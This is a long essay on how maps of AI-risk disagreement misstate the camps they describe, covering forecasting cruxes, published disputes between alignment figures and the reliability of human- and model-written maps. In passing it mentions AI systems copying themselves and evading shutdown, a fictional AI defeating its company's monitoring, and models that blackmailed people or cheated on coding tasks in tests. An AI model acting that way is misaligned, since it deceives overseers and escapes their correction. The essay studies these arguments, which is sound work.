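The forecasts barely moved between the start and the end of the project. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, when GPT-4 was new.

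The institute had chosen people for their opposing views, so they were unlikely to converge. Sanders still thought it informative that many hours of debate had changed the skeptics' views so little, because a closer look could have exposed flaws in their initial reasoning.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

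Blake and Yael show how much this question would help. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer is yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap would *widen* to about 30 points. If the answer is no, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by those odds gives

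0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Using a logarithmic measure of disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected reduction in the gap at 5.35%. Any narrowing would come from Yael worrying less after years without bad news.

Even this question may mean different things to the two sides. In a LessWrong discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's findings, a reader asked what evading deactivation involved. It might be enough for an AI to pay several cloud companies to host spare copies of itself, or the AI might have to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. Rosenberg and colleagues, crediting Lawsen, suggest that someone who expects dangerous AI will imagine an alarming way for the answer to be yes, while a skeptic will imagine one that only technically meets the criteria.

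The questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other. Research on consciousness has run into a related difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that a test on which every theory can make a prediction may be peripheral to what the theories are about.

The clearest case is a question about whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work. The median participant in each group gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast of the risk from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic would not change theirs. The groups agreed about how likely a solution was but disagreed about how much it would change the risk, which a mapmaker could easily misreport as a disagreement about whether anyone will solve alignment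 soon.

Each group was most interested in whether its own experts would change their minds. The concerned group's risk estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, halved their own estimates by 2030. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would ignore such a change. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that if they weren't convincing now, a change of mind might not be a reason to follow them. Gus could have said this even with a perfect understanding of their arguments. Part of the disagreement was about whose judgement to trust, which is not a heading in either list of best arguments.

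### Since 2023

These forecasts date from spring 2023, and participants may have changed their minds since. Two follow-ups by the institute in 2025 were about forecasts and did not repeat the exercise of stating the other side's case.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked forecasts from the 2022 tournament in which the skeptics had taken part, and found that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

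This weakens the skeptics' argument that dangerous AI is a long way off. But across all 38 questions resolved so far, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy was also unrelated to how high people thought the long-term risks were. The results therefore don't show which camp is right about 2100.

The other follow-up, a panel of experts who regularly make predictions about AI, led to a small correction of the kind a map of disagreements might also need. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had presented the experts' answers as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the question had asked what share of the panel would say that such a scenario best matched events. The institute changed its wording, and the report now says that the average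 expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

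## What happened when people described in maps of AI disagreement replied?

The forecasters in the institute's study could object while the researchers were still working. Other people saw descriptions of their views only after publication and objected in public, usually in the comments. Some of the pieces they objected to are book reviews or rebuttals rather than crux maps, but each one, like an entry in a crux map, describes what somebody believes and which belief their position most depends on.

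### Wentworth on Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth looks for what he calls a delta, which comes more naturally to him than thinking in terms of cruxes. A delta is one difference, or a few, between two people's pictures of the world that accounts for most of their disagreement once someone works through the consequences. He imagines the two pictures as computer programs that are identical except for one parameter, which is 5 in one and 0.3 in the other. The programs could then give very different answers on many subjects, and finding that parameter would be useful.

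Wentworth tests a delta on himself, not on the person he is describing. He changes the belief in his own picture of AI, works out what follows, and checks whether the result looks like the other person's view. The result can look right even if the other person reached that view by a different route. Wentworth acknowledged this limit, writing that he wasn't trying to pass Yudkowsky's "Intellectual Turing Test" and would keep using his own frames.

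Wentworth's best guess was that Yudkowsky "basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis". If the hypothesis is right, most human concepts will translate faithfully into the terms a powerful AI system thinks in. If it is wrong, developers can't reliably tell the system what they want, because the system has no good equivalent for their words. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would have its own alien idea of a human, and might replace people with something that fitted the idea equally well but needed fewer resources. Wentworth wrote that a 99% chance of doom would seem entirely reasonable to him in such a world. He gave Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about the hypothesis.

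The guess was based on Yudkowsky's statement that an AI doesn't think with the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

Yudkowsky replied with a more graded view. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects its concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern actions, and most when they depend on the thinker's own workings. His example was "easy to understand". For a person, that phrase has to do with effort, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) are largely made of concepts like this.

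Wentworth had qualified his description somewhat by writing that Yudkowsky expects alien concepts "at least in the places which matter". Values and corrigibility are surely among those places, so this part of the reply refines the entry more than it refutes it.

The more serious allegation was about the crux. Yudkowsky said it was his doubts about current training methods, but Wentworth shares those doubts. Wentworth added that his hopes for alignment mostly don't depend on those methods, and that the same doubts separate him from more optimistic researchers.

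They made little further progress. About a year and a half later, Wentworth returned to the example of "easy to understand". He had first thought that of course an AI wouldn't use the concept as people do, and then wondered why Yudkowsky thought it relevant. A commenter who had worked at MIRI recalled that Yudkowsky had seemed *more* optimistic than they were about translating between human and AI concepts.

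### Wentworth on Christiano

The companion post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, drew sharper objections. In it, Wentworth guessed that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks it is generally easy to check whether a solution to a problem is good. Wentworth noted that Christiano sometimes phrases this as "verification is easier than generation", but thought Christiano's underlying intuition was somewhat stronger than that.

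Wentworth then traced the belief through a wide range of subjects. He expected that if he thoroughly researched a household object such as a chair or a refrigerator, he would find a fault that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix such faults, he thought, because buyers don't know what to look for. In his account, someone who thinks checking is easy should expect these faults to be rare and trust large organisations more. That person would also happily give alignment research to AI systems, because people could tell whether the work was good, and would expect smoother AI progress, because programmers would already have noticed and fixed most inefficient software. Wentworth thought there was approximately no chance that Christiano was right.

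An editor at LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, featured it and praised its simplicity. The editor thought it captured much of the difference between the two men "fairly accurately" and invited someone on Christiano's side, perhaps from his research centre, to say whether they agreed.

Mark Xu, who has worked with Christiano, did not think Wentworth's characterisation of Christiano was accurate at all. He clarified to another reader that he thought Wentworth was wrong about both Christiano and verification. Xu doubted that Christiano thinks either that verification is generally easy or that delegation is fundamentally workable. As evidence, he said that Christiano hires well because he knows how hard it is to tell whether someone is good at their job.

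Rohin Shah explained the objection more fully. He and Christiano claim that verification is easier than generation, which he called a completely different claim from "verification is easy." Their claim can be true even when verification is hard. Suppose a buyer needs 200 hours to find everything wrong with a refrigerator, and an engineer needs 20,000 hours to design a better one. Checking the refrigerator is hard, but it takes only 1% of the design time. Wentworth's examples of hidden faults would all be true in that case, and so would the comparative claim he used them to argue against.

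Shah did allow that he and Christiano might be fooling themselves, and that their intuitions might really come from the stronger claim. But he didn't think it mattered much to his views, and went through the supposed consequences to show why. He thinks well of large organisations because he has noticed that they often do better than small ones. He also has a separate argument for giving safety research to AI:

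1. Suppose people have AI systems twice as smart as they are, and need to align systems four times as smart.
2. Perhaps they failed to align the first systems. Further research by people alone is then unlikely to change much, so little is lost by asking the AI systems to help.
3. Perhaps they succeeded. Then the help of those systems surely improves the odds.
4. Either way, people should use the AI systems for safety research.

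A critic could attack the second step by arguing that misaligned systems might use the work to do damage that people would otherwise have avoided, in which case checking their work would matter. But Shah's conclusion doesn't start from a belief that checking is easy, so Wentworth had misstated the belief and, if Shah is right, had also wrongly treated it as a crux.

Xu accused Wentworth of sliding from the claim that some properties are hard to verify to the stronger claim that most important properties are. Wentworth replied that he didn't need the stronger claim. He argued that delegating alignment is in trouble if even one property is both hard to verify and necessary for human survival, such as whether an AI is strategically deceiving people. On reflection, he added that he might endorse one version of the stronger claim.

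Christiano himself didn't reply, according to one reader of the discussion. Another commenter wrote that Christiano had withdrawn from public debate about AI safety after going to work for the US government, so his silence is weak evidence of whether he accepted the description. Xu and Shah know his views well, but they were speaking for him, and Xu said he was more comfortable answering questions about his own views than about Christiano's. At least one other reader who sided with Christiano was content to argue the issue in Wentworth's terms.

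The editor took the objections seriously and thought it more likely that featuring the post had been a mistake, but still gave the post at least a 35% chance of proving a good rough guide to Christiano's outlook. A well-informed reader had found the post clear and accurate until people closer to the view objected.

### Bensinger on MacAskill

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes MIRI's case for a global halt. In a short review of the book on Twitter, Will MacAskill called the proposed halt extremely unlikely, possibly harmful if governments implemented it badly, and a distraction from more concrete work.

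In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger tried to reconstruct the worldview behind the review. He listed several premises and wrote that, on MacAskill's own account, the plan seemed to fail if any of them was false. This made every premise a crux. MacAskill answered point by point. Besides the mistakes about government monitoring and about things being "totally fine", he objected to these descriptions:

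| What Bensinger wrote about MacAskill | MacAskill's answer |
|---|---|
| More or less calls on governments to sit back | Rejects this and wants many measures at once, including ways to slow an explosion in AI progress |
| Thinks AI systems that do AI research won't speed things up too much | Expects massive acceleration and considers it the key challenge |
| Trusts the builders of superintelligence to use their power wisely | Rejects this and expects people to make a mess of the future even if alignment works |
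| Would put all humanity's eggs in one basket | Thinks this fits the book's plan better than his own |
| Advocates racing to superintelligence as fast as possible | Rejects this, and has written about the need to slow the most dangerous period |

MacAskill saw some truth in two of these. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will see three to five years' worth of progress in one year, which is milder than some forecasts. He is also unsure whether to speed up or slow down AI development *today* but leans slightly towards speeding it up, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for support for a race. He reasons that an explosion in AI progress would be slower if it started sooner, because a shortage of computing power would hold it back, and that society would start paying attention earlier.

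These errors concern conclusions, reasons and confidence, and they also undermine Bensinger's claim about cruxes. MacAskill rejected most of the premises and remained more optimistic than Bensinger, so his optimism can't have depended on all of them.

#### How a careful reader got it wrong

Bensinger had hedged his account with phrases like "as far as I can tell". It still shocked Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who knows MacAskill and at first took it for a ridiculous straw man. Shlegeris asked how Bensinger had read MacAskill's statement that the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI was "enormously important". Bensinger, who later posted their conversation, said the line hadn't stood out to him. He thought it could be a polite way of describing a risk of one in 10,000, which would still be among the worst that society faces. He also remembered an earlier MacAskill who had seemed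 mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. (MacAskill denied this too, and said that even his first book treated preventing them as a top cause.)

Shlegeris suspected that the mistake came from a habit. In his experience, people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "plan Y guarantees that this will be fine", although Y may not be a plan and the speaker said only "probably".

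Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also blamed the review's wording. Taken literally, one paragraph meant that stopping AI companies from charging ahead as they have been would probably be counterproductive. Habryka thought MacAskill meant only to reject an immediate global ban with crude tools, and MacAskill agreed that he had worded the passage poorly.

Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident and linked to the corrections from the top of his post. He still thought that most people would read the review as he had, and that MacAskill had played down his own worries. Shlegeris disagreed, partly because AI systems he had asked to compare Bensinger's summary with the review found the summary inaccurate and unfair based on the review alone. A mapmaker can run the same check in a minute before publishing. It can catch errors in summarizing a text, but it can't detect when the author's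 views differ from what they wrote.

Bensinger's own remedy was better suited to finding cruxes. He said he should have presented MacAskill with dilemmas of the form "if you believe this, then that bad consequence follows" and asked him which side he would choose. Bensinger also thought MacAskill had misrepresented MIRI a dozen times, and found it funny how little people seemed to care.

When MacAskill replied, he had GPT-5 Pro summarize the book's argument so that his own biases wouldn't affect the summary. A reader of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on LessWrong restated MacAskill's position as a wish to do smaller things instead of the one big thing that would work, and asked, "Is that right?" This was close to Carl Rogers's rule, but the restatement was hardly neutral, and MacAskill had already said he was unlikely to respond further.

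### Collier on the book

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier traced the book's argument to essays from about 2005 to 2008. They describe an AI system that rapidly improves itself until it far exceeds humanity, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion, or FOOM. Collier complained that the book barely mentions this idea and doesn't defend it, although it was "load-bearing for everything that follows".

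Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He accepted that MIRI had talked about an intelligence explosion throughout its existence, and that Yudkowsky still considers one at least somewhat likely. But he denied that the book's argument depends on one. In the fictional disaster in the book's second part, the AI can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. Harms said the authors chose this scenario to show that their argument holds without an explosion.

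Harms also tested the claim using a summary of the book that another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, had broken into numbered points. He asked whether each point needed an explosion. The first four didn't seem to: superintelligence is possible, AI minds are alien and poorly understood, training can't simply make them nice, and almost any AI would want power. He guessed that Collier thought the explosion was necessary for the fifth, which is that humanity gets only one chance.

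Harms thought that point still held as well. If astronomers discovered an asteroid so late that people had one chance to deflect it, existing spacecraft and past experience would still be useful. People would have only one chance because failure would kill everyone, however familiar the problem was. For the same reason, he rejected Collier's statement that Yudkowsky considers present-day alignment work "irrelevant". He thought Yudkowsky would call it insufficient, but said he was guessing and attributed the answer to "my shoulder-Eliezer".

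#### Two meanings of "load-bearing"

Clara Collier replied that she had tried several finer distinctions in her drafts but ended up with the most extreme wording, which she now agreed was inaccurate. She kept the weaker claim that the book's case requires a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems, even if the break isn't an explosion of self-improvement. She wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have told a story that doesn't need such a break, and "I just disagree with them!"

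Her reply separates two questions that the term "load-bearing" conflates. The first is whether Yudkowsky and Soares would change their minds if they became convinced that AI would progress gradually. They can answer that, and Harms says they wouldn't. The second is whether their argument works if progress is gradual. They have no special authority on that, because people can be mistaken about what their own arguments require. A crux map can include the answer to the first as the camp's belief and a critic's answer to the second as an objection. MacAskill did roughly this in his review, reporting Yudkowsky's view that gradual progress makes little difference and then explaining why he thought it was misguided.

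Collier also thought readers had misunderstood her as believing that gradual progress would make everything fine. She believed it *might*, and that a book announcing certain death had to rule that out. A weaker claim would have satisfied her, because she agrees that there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies. She proposed that the crux was instead whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. In her view, an AI smarter than any human expert could still try to take over the world and fail, because taking over requires things like laboratory experiments that intelligence can't speed up. People could then learn from its attempt.

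The discussion then moved to details about Sable, the book's fictional AI. One commenter thought every sentence in a paragraph of Collier's might be false. For example, she had written that Sable develops a private way of reasoning in numbers instead of words, when the human engineers had built that in. Collier conceded the detail. But another commenter pointed out that a corrected sentence would have supported her point just as well, because Sable does later develop a new way of thinking that defeats the company's monitoring. A mapmaker who receives factual corrections should check how many affect the claim about the crux.

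### Barnett and colleagues on Yudkowsky and Soares

Matthew Barnett and two co-founders of the AI company Mechanize attacked the book from a position further from its own. They wanted to answer people who say Mechanize's work will destroy the world, but found no single text that speaks for the AI safety community, so they chose the one they thought came closest to a canonical case for doom. That choice meant deciding who belongs to the camp. MacAskill, for example, puts himself and several well-known safety researchers in a group that thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but between 1% and 40%. Refuting the book wouldn't refute their position.

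According to Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the book's central thesis is that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They say the book supports this with an analogy to evolution, arguing that just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream, nobody will be able to predict what a trained AI comes to want.

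They object that training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network, while evolution can adjust only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training is therefore more like raising a child. Someone who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Bensinger had already rejected this account of the book's reasoning in his reply to MacAskill. The book discusses how engineering differs from evolution, he wrote, and doesn't rest its main case on the analogy. He gave a version that leaves evolution out:

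1. Training a mind for success tends to fill it with many internal drives that balance one another under training conditions.
2. Existing AI systems show many signs of such drives.
3. Developers suppress the symptoms without finding the causes, so the balance may fail when conditions change.

If Bensinger is right, Barnett and colleagues misjudged which reason the case depends on. But they quoted the book at length, and a reader can see why they thought the comparison with evolution was central.

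A second dispute is over what the theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". Harms had written that AI systems too weak to take over might have no such thoughts, because they wouldn't yet help the systems get anything. Bensinger compared such a system to a general with too few soldiers for a coup. Tests on that general reveal little about what he would do with a large army, even if he gains only one soldier a day.

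This correction doesn't obviously help the book. Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems, and their complaint looks stronger the more faithfully a map reports the book's view that good behaviour now proves little. Yudkowsky and Soares cite present-day evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are recognisably human. The dispute is then about whether such behaviour supports a theory of alien drives, and an endorsed entry would describe it that way.

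The essay handled the speed of progress more carefully than Collier's review had. Barnett and colleagues asked why anyone should expect a sharp line between AI too weak to be dangerous and AI too strong to stop. They then reported that Yudkowsky and Soares deny that speed matters much. They quoted the pair's analogy of captive dragons that will roast their owners whether they grow up quickly or slowly, before arguing that the analogy fails.

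After a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first objections there came from other readers, not from Yudkowsky or Soares. Some defended arguments from logic, saying that the dangerous behaviour might not appear until AI systems were very capable. One called the argument about alien preferences a redherring, arguing that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish desires could be just as dangerous. That reader accepted that the argument was Yudkowsky and Soares's own, but wished the essay had "tried to make it stronger before refuting it".

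#### An older dispute about what MIRI had said

Barnett had a similar argument with MIRI in 2023. After rereading its older writing on specifying human values, he took MIRI to have said that it would be hard to produce something that judges outcomes roughly as people do, and he thought GPT-4 came close to doing so. Yudkowsky and other MIRI staff replied that he had misread them. They said they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett answered that they had misread him, because he had never claimed they expected AI to lack that understanding. He was arguing that people now had a usable judge of outcomes, which he thought MIRI had once considered difficult to get.

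MIRI's staff alleged that their past reasoning had been misstated. People are good authorities on what they believe now, but less so on what they argued ten years ago, because they may read their later views into old essays and anyone can consult those essays. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues raised this suspicion about Yudkowsky and Soares, writing that the two were either reinterpreting their past claims or had made them too vague to be wrong. An entry about a camp's history therefore needs dated quotations as well as the camp's approval. Even then, the two sides may dispute what the quotations meant, as Barnett and MIRI did.

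### What the disputes have in common

Bensinger's post is the only one in which the person described rejected a list of conclusions outright. In most of the other disputes, the people who replied accepted that the belief was at least close to one they held, but denied that it played the role in their thinking that the writer had given it. Yudkowsky does expect alien concepts, Shah does think checking is easier than making, and MIRI did write about intelligence explosions for years. Quotations would have supported much of what the mapmakers wrote.

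The disputed wording also tended to be more absolute than the view it described. "Easier" became "easy", "insufficient" became "irrelevant", and a risk of 1–10% became a belief that all would be well. In Yeomans's study, by contrast, partisans who imitated each other's views on ObamaCare made them milder. The task may explain the difference. His participants were trying to sound like the other side, while these writers were mostly explaining why it was wrong, and an absolute claim is easier to refute.

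Misreading seldom ran in one direction. Wentworth, Bensinger, Collier and Barnett each described someone else's view, and each complained that they or their own side had been misread too. We can't take all of these complaints at face value, since people who have just made a public mistake have a reason to say that the other side made one too. But some were plainly sincere attempts to narrow the argument, and in hers Collier offered a better candidate for the crux than she had in her review.

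The replies also differ as evidence because only some came from the people described. Yudkowsky and MacAskill answered for themselves, while Xu and Shah answered for Christiano, and Harms answered for two colleagues whose book he had not written. The readers who defended Yudkowsky and Soares against Barnett and colleagues spoke only for themselves, so their comments don't show whether the two men would endorse the essay's description.

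These cases can't show how often maps are wrong, because they include only people who replied, and people who feel well described have little reason to say so in public. Suppose that 80 of 100 published entries are accurate, and that people reply to half of the inaccurate entries but only one in twenty of the accurate ones. Ten of the 14 replies would be about inaccurate entries, so someone who collected them might conclude that maps are wrong about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

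## How often do published maps of AI strategy misstate a side?

Measuring how often maps misstate a side requires counting the accurate entries as well as the disputed ones. The ten maps in the table below don't include that count, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. Readers can still sort them by whether the mapmaker consulted the people described.

Two of them date from 2019. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* is Cottier and Shah's diagram, and *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* separates several reasons for worrying about AI that people might otherwise treat as one. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) expanded the diagram into a larger model that can include probability estimates. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, a 2026 essay, sorts opinion into ten positions on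 five questions, such as whether governments should regulate AI before it does harm.

Language models did most of the work on two other maps. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used them to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. The other map is a wiki about AI and the long-term future whose creator had language models write every page.

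| Map | Who it describes | Check on the description | Known objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) | Alignment researchers | Eight named people commented on drafts | None about a misstated view |
| *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) | People worried about AI, by argument | Researchers gave feedback, including DeepMind's safety team | None known |
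| *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) | Sides in debates about catastrophic AI risk | "Engagement with experts" | None known |
| Wentworth on Yudkowsky (2024) | Yudkowsky | Public comments | Yudkowsky put the crux elsewhere |
| Wentworth on Christiano (2024) | Christiano | Public comments | Xu and Shah rejected the belief and its role |
| Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) | Skeptical and concerned forecasters | Each side summarised the other, and participants commented | Some disliked the name "skeptic" |
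| Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) | Two opposing groups of authors | Both groups signed | None known |
| Truong and colleagues (2025) | Optimistic and pessimistic podcast guests | Two doctoral students compared the output with summaries | None known |
| Cosmos Institute (2026) | Ten positions on five questions | None reported | None known |
| AI-written wiki (undated) | Many people and organisations | The creator invited feedback | None known |

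### Maps that people wrote

Only the joint essay by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues gave both camps a veto over every sentence, and it lists agreements rather than cruxes. The other checks are harder to judge, because an acknowledgement shows that somebody read a draft, but not what the mapmaker asked them or what changed as a result. Cottier and Shah's eight readers included Eric Drexler, whose picture of advanced AI as a collection of separate services appears in their diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't listed, although the diagram's notes attribute a view to MIRI.

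Readers who commented on the diagram mostly disputed its arrows or said that something was missing. One pointed out that it had no box for when advanced AI will arrive, and another that it left out the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Omissions like these can also misdescribe a camp, because someone whose position depends on AI researchers being careful won't find that reason in the diagram.

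Another reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to people being outcompeted economically. Months later, a mapmaker replied with a likely explanation, but said that nobody had written the reason down in detail and that the original one was no longer certain. Without a detailed record of the reason, a camp has little chance of checking the arrow.

Cosmos Institute aimed to state each view "in terms its serious proponents would recognize". That is a demanding standard, close to an ideological Turing test, but the essay doesn't mention showing the entries to any proponents. On alignment, the institute's own Harry Law represents one side and MIRI the other, so the institute could easily check the first entry with him.

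The entry on MIRI probably needed the check more. It attributes the danger to developers specifying a slightly wrong goal, which becomes fatal as the AI system pursuing it grows more capable. But Yudkowsky told Wentworth that he doubts whether current machine learning can reliably point a system at *any* goal its builders intend. If so, a perfectly specified goal wouldn't save anyone. The entry gets MIRI's conclusion right, but MIRI's leaders might well call the reason it gives secondary.

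The essay also reports that Yudkowsky dismisses alignment work and some other safety research as "inadequate distractions". Harms had guessed that he would call such work insufficient. "Inadequate" fits that guess, but "distractions" may not. These are only predictions of how MIRI's staff would rate the entry.

Readers liked the essay, and one called it well-balanced and comprehensive. Another, commenting on the Cosmos Institute site, wrote that none of the ten positions captured their own group's work, but still called the map accurate for what it covers. None of the commenters can be identified as one of the people described, so their praise shows only that the essay seems fair to onlookers.

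### Maps that language models made

Truong and colleagues built a more elaborate map and report much more about its quality. In their 2026 revision, two language models each summarise what a guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and a third merges the summaries. The models then extract each conclusion and its premises, including unstated premises that the guest's argument depends on. They label each conclusion optimistic or pessimistic on a given topic, pair up opposing conclusions, and look for the premises that conflict.

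One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found seven conflicts between them and classed three as roots, meaning they don't depend on any of the others. The two men disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies when the first failure could leave no chance to find one.

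The models identify a root conflict by judging whether settling it would dissolve another conflict between the two speakers. This resembles the test for a false crux, with two differences. First, the false-crux test checks whether a person would change their conclusion, and settling a root may not change either man's. LeCun could concede one root and remain an optimist because of the other two, just as someone with eight supporting beliefs can give one up and keep their conclusion. Second, the models answer for the speakers. For conflicts about existential risk, both of the working models matched the final classification 72.5% of the time. This measures agreement among the models, which could all be wrong about LeCun.

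#### How good the extraction was

Truong and colleagues had two doctoral students extract conclusions and reasoning from 30 of the summaries, then judge what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. For the June 2026 output, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found anything invented. This is a large improvement, but the second round used the same 30 summaries, so it may overstate how well the system works on others if the first round's complaints guided the changes.

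The students checked the chains against summaries written by language models, so a chain could match its summary and still be wrong if the summary misreported the guest. They judged the extraction but not the later search for roots, the step that comes closest to naming cruxes. Truong and colleagues didn't ask any of the guests whether the map described their views correctly.

One of the accepted differences shows why the guests' opinion could matter. A student listed the claim that AI and the internet would increase inequality and concentrate power as a conclusion of the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The models turned it into a premise for a different conclusion, that debates about aligning human-level AI are a distraction. The student considered that reasonable, and in a summary it is. In a crux map, it would change the belief's role in Ng's reasoning, and people objected to this kind of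 change most often in the disputes over maps of AI disagreement.

Unstated premises raise the same problem. In the 2025 version, the models listed twelve premises for one of LeCun's conclusions, including four they had inferred. One inferred premise was that AI safety will develop in much the same way as safety in other complex technologies. LeCun may well believe this, since he compares AI to jet engines, but only he can say whether he relies on it. Truong and colleagues aim to describe the arguments people express and don't claim to capture anyone's complete thinking. The text of an argument is enough for that purpose, but a map of why people believe what they do would need more than the text.

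*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a 2025 thesis, takes an approach similar to that of the MTAIR project's models, using software to extract networks of linked probabilities from written arguments. The software's creator refined it using feedback from advisers, subject experts and potential users. Any such system has to guess at reasons an author left out.

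The creator of the AI-written wiki warns more bluntly that a percentage without a citation may well be the model's guess. If a page gives a camp's confidence as 30% without a citation, that might be a number nobody in the camp has ever stated. The creator also says that the wiki is meant to represent something like the median view among longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. A basic page costs about $3 to $6, according to the creator, so anyone can publish entries far faster than the people described can read them.

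### Why complaints don't give a rate

Two of the ten maps, both by Wentworth, drew a public objection that the map had misstated someone's belief or the role of that belief. This doesn't establish that about 20% of maps are wrong.

Let *c* be the share of maps that draw an objection, *a* the chance that someone objects if a map is wrong, and *b* the chance that someone objects even though it is accurate. The share of maps that are wrong, *e*, is then

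e = (c − b) / (a − b)

Nobody knows *a* or *b*, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. Each row of the following table fits an objection rate of exactly 20%:

| Chance of an objection to a wrong map | Chance of an objection to an accurate map | Share of maps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 0% | 80% |
| 60% | 20% | 0% |

The third row is plausible. If half of the misdescribed people see the map and half of those reply, only a quarter of wrong maps draw an objection. People who say nothing may agree with their entry, not care, or not know it exists. The podcast guests, for instance, would have to find an academic paper and look for themselves in it.

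A collection of famous disputes also over-represents maps of famous people's views. Yudkowsky has thousands of readers who might tell him when a mapmaker misreads him, and other people will link to his reply. A little-known supporter of a pause who finds the same mistake may leave a comment that nobody notices.

The place of publication also affects how informative silence is. Wentworth's posts appeared on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky, Shah and Xu all comment, so silence there is slightly more informative than silence about a journal article. This counts a little in favour of Cottier and Shah's diagram, which appeared on the same site. But the diagram mostly lists questions and seldom shows who believes what, so people had less to object to.

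Even if every error drew a complaint and no accurate map did, ten maps would be too few. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when the sample is small. For an observed share *p* among *n* maps, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Two disputed maps out of ten gives a range of about 6% to 51%. If complaints about the word "skeptic" make the study by Rosenberg and colleagues a third, the range becomes 11% to 60%. The formula also assumes a random sample of all maps, but these ten are just well known or easy to find. Narrowing the range to about ten percentage points either way would take a random sample of roughly 60 maps.

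Whole maps are a poor unit to count because a map with more claims has more chances to contain an error. If 2% of all claims about camps are wrong and errors occur independently, a map with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one error, while a map with two claims has a 4% chance. Counting disputed maps would make the longer map seem much less reliable, although its author was just as careful.

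### A study that would give a rate

An auditor would have to finalize the list of maps before looking at any reactions to them. The list could include every map of AI strategy published between 2019 and 2026 that meets a written definition, or a random sample if there are too many.

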